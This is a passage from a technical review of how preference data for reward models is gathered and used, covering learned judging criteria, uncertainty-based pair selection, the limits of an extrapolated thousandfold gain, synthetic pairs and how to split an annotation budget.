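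The criteria did help train a policy. The researchers had the judge label pairs of answers to real user prompts, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the labels with DPO. The trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 54.2%, which rose to 57.0% after a correction for style. A policy trained with a Skywork reward model scored 55.1% but fell to 50.3% after the correction. Several of the learned criteria reward clarity and concision, which probably discouraged padding.

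*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses more labels and writes new criteria for each prompt. A model with 235 billion parameters examines the chosen and rejected answers in each of 3,000 pairs and must support every claim with a quotation from the text. It then writes a short list of criteria, which stays in the dataset only if a judge following it reproduces the original label. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these lists learns to write criteria for other prompts. Using those criteria, an untrained judge of the same size averaged 85.8% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, against 81.4% for the best conventional reward model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters. Training the judge on another 3,000 examples raised its average to 87.0%. The method needs few human labels, but it relies on the judgment of a very large model and inherits that model's biases.

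Criteria can also go out of date as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore draws new criteria from pairs of the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. It reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over using only criteria that people wrote in advance.

### Do written criteria carry quirks?

Criteria inferred from preference pairs probably inherit the annotator's quirks, because these methods keep a criterion only if it reproduces her label. *OpenRubrics* (2025), which infers criteria from a much larger set of pairs, filters them in the same way. Suppose an annotator prefers any answer that mentions a doctor, and in one pair she picks a less accurate answer for that reason. A criterion about accuracy fails the check, so the language model revises it until it has one that passes, such as "recommends professional help". The check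 doesn't separate good reasons from rationalisations, and nobody asks the annotator why she chose that answer.

With only 70 pairs, even a few labels that come from quirks or slips can matter. If a tenth of the labels do, there are about seven of them, and the method makes up to ten attempts to explain each one. The next step may even favour the resulting criteria, because it keeps those that differ from the rest of the list, and an odd criterion is more likely to differ than a sensible one.

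An odd criterion in the list may do less harm than the same quirk in a reward model trained on the same 70 pairs. The judge also uses its pretrained knowledge of what makes a good answer, so it may give the criterion little weight. And a person can read the list and delete "recommends professional help", or limit it to medical questions, but nobody can edit 2,048 numerical weights that way. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that compresses preferences into a few principles, proposes reading those principles to detect annotators' biases. It averaged 84.5% on the four benchmarks in Xie and colleagues' tests, almost as high as their own method. Reading the list works best for criteria that look odd. A criterion that looks harmless, such as "is thorough", may still lead a judge to reward length.

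Xie and colleagues got nearly the same average from human labels (84.6%) as from labels based on GPT-4's scores (84.4%). They take this to mean that the method is robust. It could equally mean that most of the criteria come from the language model's own ideas about good answers, in which case the labels, quirks included, hardly matter. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by writing a separate list of criteria from each of several annotators' labels and testing each list on the other annotators' labels. Each annotator would need to label only 70 pairs, and the criteria that recur across lists would be the safest to keep.

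### Choosing which pair to ask about

Most preference datasets contain whatever pairs the starting policy produced. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead used the reward model to choose the pairs. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on 200,000 varied prompts.

The baseline is the usual offline procedure: developers collect all the labels on the starting policy's answers, train a reward model, and then train the policy. In the online version, developers update both models after every 64 labels. The policy generates new answers, an annotator compares some of them, the reward model learns from the choices, and the policy takes a small step towards answers the reward model scores highly. The labels therefore always concern answers the current policy might give.

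Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the policy's training signal for every answer. Without the constant, an answer's signal is its predicted probability of winning the comparison minus one half, so an answer with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. The constant makes the push away from losing answers slightly weaker than the push towards winning ones.

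To choose pairs, the system needs to estimate where the reward model is uncertain. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, all taking the same hidden states as input. Each network has a fixed random part and a part trained on the labels. The random parts make the networks' predictions differ at first, and training brings the predictions closer together only where the labels bear on them.

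For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 ensemble members predicts the probability that one answer in a pair beats the other, and the system sends annotators the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label would help resolve the disagreement. If they all predict 50%, the variance is zero. Every member then predicts that people would split evenly, so one more label would add little information.

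In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing pairs at random would use many labels on near-identical answers like the first pair.

### A tenfold gain and a thousandfold projection

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method reached the same win rate against the starting policy as the offline procedure did with 200,000, a measured gain of more than ten times. Choosing which pairs to label explains only part of this gain, because updating online with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the offline procedure.

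The paper's abstract also mentions a gain of 1,000 times, which is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to each method's results:

```
win rate = 1 - 0.5 × (n / a)^(-b)
```

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants that differ between the methods. If the curves are extrapolated, the online method would reach the same win rate with one million labels as the offline method with one billion. But the offline experiments stopped at about 200,000 labels, so this projection assumes the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as were tested.

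Small errors in the curves have large effects when they are extrapolated that far. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the online method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also lets the win rate approach 100%, which can't happen if real users disagree about which answers are better. The tenfold result is strong evidence that the usual way of collecting labels is wasteful, but the thousandfold figure is best treated as a hypothesis.

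### What a simulated annotator leaves out

The preference labels in this experiment came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, not directly from people. The labels were sampled at random according to their Bradley-Terry probabilities. The same reward model then scored the finished policies, so a policy that exploited that model's flaws would have counted as an improvement.

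Like the gold models in the overoptimisation experiments, this judge has no individual quirks, so the study can't show how selection would interact with real annotators' habits. They would probably interact badly, because the method selects pairs on which the existing labels have little bearing. A single label on such a pair changes the reward model a lot, even if the label reflects a quirk. Once the 100 members have learned that label, they agree, the variance falls, and the method selects other pairs.

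Choosing better comparisons shrinks only the noise term in the earlier variance formula. In the medical-caution example, if the share of relevant pairs rose from one in a hundred to one in ten, an annotator's quirk would outweigh the noise after 160 labels instead of 1,600. Further labels from her would soon stop helping, so with a small team the saving in labels could run out early.

The system can also miss values inherited from the pretrained model. All 100 ensemble members take the hidden states of one Gemma model as input, so they may share a leaning that comes from Gemma. Their predictions would then agree, and the system would not request human labels to check that leaning.

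Sending each uncertain pair to people from different groups would address the first problem. If their choices conflict, the members learn that the pair is contested instead of learning one person's answer. Including members built on a second base model would help with the other problem. Both ideas still need a test with real annotators. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 would also be difficult in practice, because it takes more than 300 rounds of labelling and training, and annotators would have to keep pace with the training.

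### Extra pairs from the same labels

Synthetic pairs can enlarge a small dataset without more labelling. Tao and colleagues make them from hidden states, without generating text. A small network compresses each answer's hidden state to 16 numbers, adds a little random noise and expands the result into a new hidden state. They then treat the variations on chosen answers as better than the variations on rejected ones.

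With 1,000 labelled pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, expanding the dataset eightfold raised the gold score of the selected answers from 1.43 to 2.20. The best method that used a language model to write new answers reached 1.93 and took 18 times as long to generate them. With 100 labelled pairs, a fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. The compression step matters, because adding noise directly to the hidden states barely helped.

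These pairs contain no new information about what people want. They work more like regularisation, because they teach the reward model that answers close to a preferred one should also score well. The method aims to preserve the order of the original labels, and Tao and colleagues prove that it approximately does so. A quirk in one label therefore carries over to every pair made from it, and 8,000 pairs made from 1,000 labels still reflect only 1,000 human judgements.

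A developer can also change how the compared answers are picked, for example by using the best of N generated answers as the chosen one. A larger N widens the gap in quality but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers, so *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs but required twice as many generated answers.

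The labels there came from a reward model, which can score 16 answers far more easily than a person can. According to the paper, a knockout tournament finds the best of N answers in about log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes 15 comparisons. Labeling 2,048 pairs this way would take about 31,000 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as labeling 8,192 ordinary pairs. The smaller set saves human work only when people can spot the best answer at a glance, as they might with images, or when a model draws up a shortlist for them.

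The paper's other suggestion, which adds no work for annotators, is to generate answers whose quality falls between that of the answers the reward model will have to tell apart. For safety, that means including plenty of mediocre answers between the harmful and the acceptable ones. This improved accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed sum can spend it on more people, more prompts or repeat labels. None of the experiments above varied all three under one budget, so the best guide is a calculation with the variance formula. Let h be the cost of recruiting and training one person, c the cost of one label, and q the share of pairs that differ in the feature of interest. The error is smallest when the last dollar spent on new people reduces it as much as the last dollar spent on labels, which happens at

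```
labels per person = √( 16 × h / (c × q) )
```

The 16 is the earlier ratio of the noise in one label to the variance of people's tastes. With $50,000, labels at $1 each and q = 0.1, the best division is:

| Cost of adding one person | Labels per person | People | Total labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.04 |
| $100 | 126 | 221 | 27,900 | 0.05 |
| $1,000 | 400 | 36 | 14,300 | 0.10 |

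When annotators are expensive to train, a team about as large as OpenAI's for InstructGPT turns out to be a sensible choice. Hiring only ten people at $1,000 each would leave money for 40,000 labels, but the error would rise to 0.16. The exact number of people matters less near the best team size. In the middle row, hiring 100 people instead of 221 would raise the error only from 0.05 to 0.06.

When pairs are chosen better, it pays to use more annotators and collect fewer labels from each. If better selection raised q from 0.1 to 0.5, the best division in the middle row would be 319 people with 57 labels each, and the error would fall to 0.035. A developer who adopts online selection but keeps the same team of annotators loses part of this benefit.

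Each training label should normally go to a new prompt. A second label on an old pair provides about as much information about that pair's features as a first label on a similar new pair, but the new pair may also cover features that the old one lacks. Relabeling also rarely saves time, because the second annotator has to read both answers from the beginning.

Repeat labels are more useful for measurement. About 225 pairs judged by two people each are enough to estimate an agreement rate near 72% with a standard error of 3 points, though estimating it separately for each of ten kinds of prompt would take ten times as many. Each test pair should have several judges. In the earlier example of a pool that splits 83% to 17% on every pair, using the majority of three judges as the test label would raise a perfect reward model's accuracy from 83% to 92%, making real differences between reward models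 easier to see. In the middle row of the table, each person could use 15 of their 126 labels on pairs that others also judge and 8 on repeats of their own earlier choices, leaving about 100 for prompts that nobody else sees.
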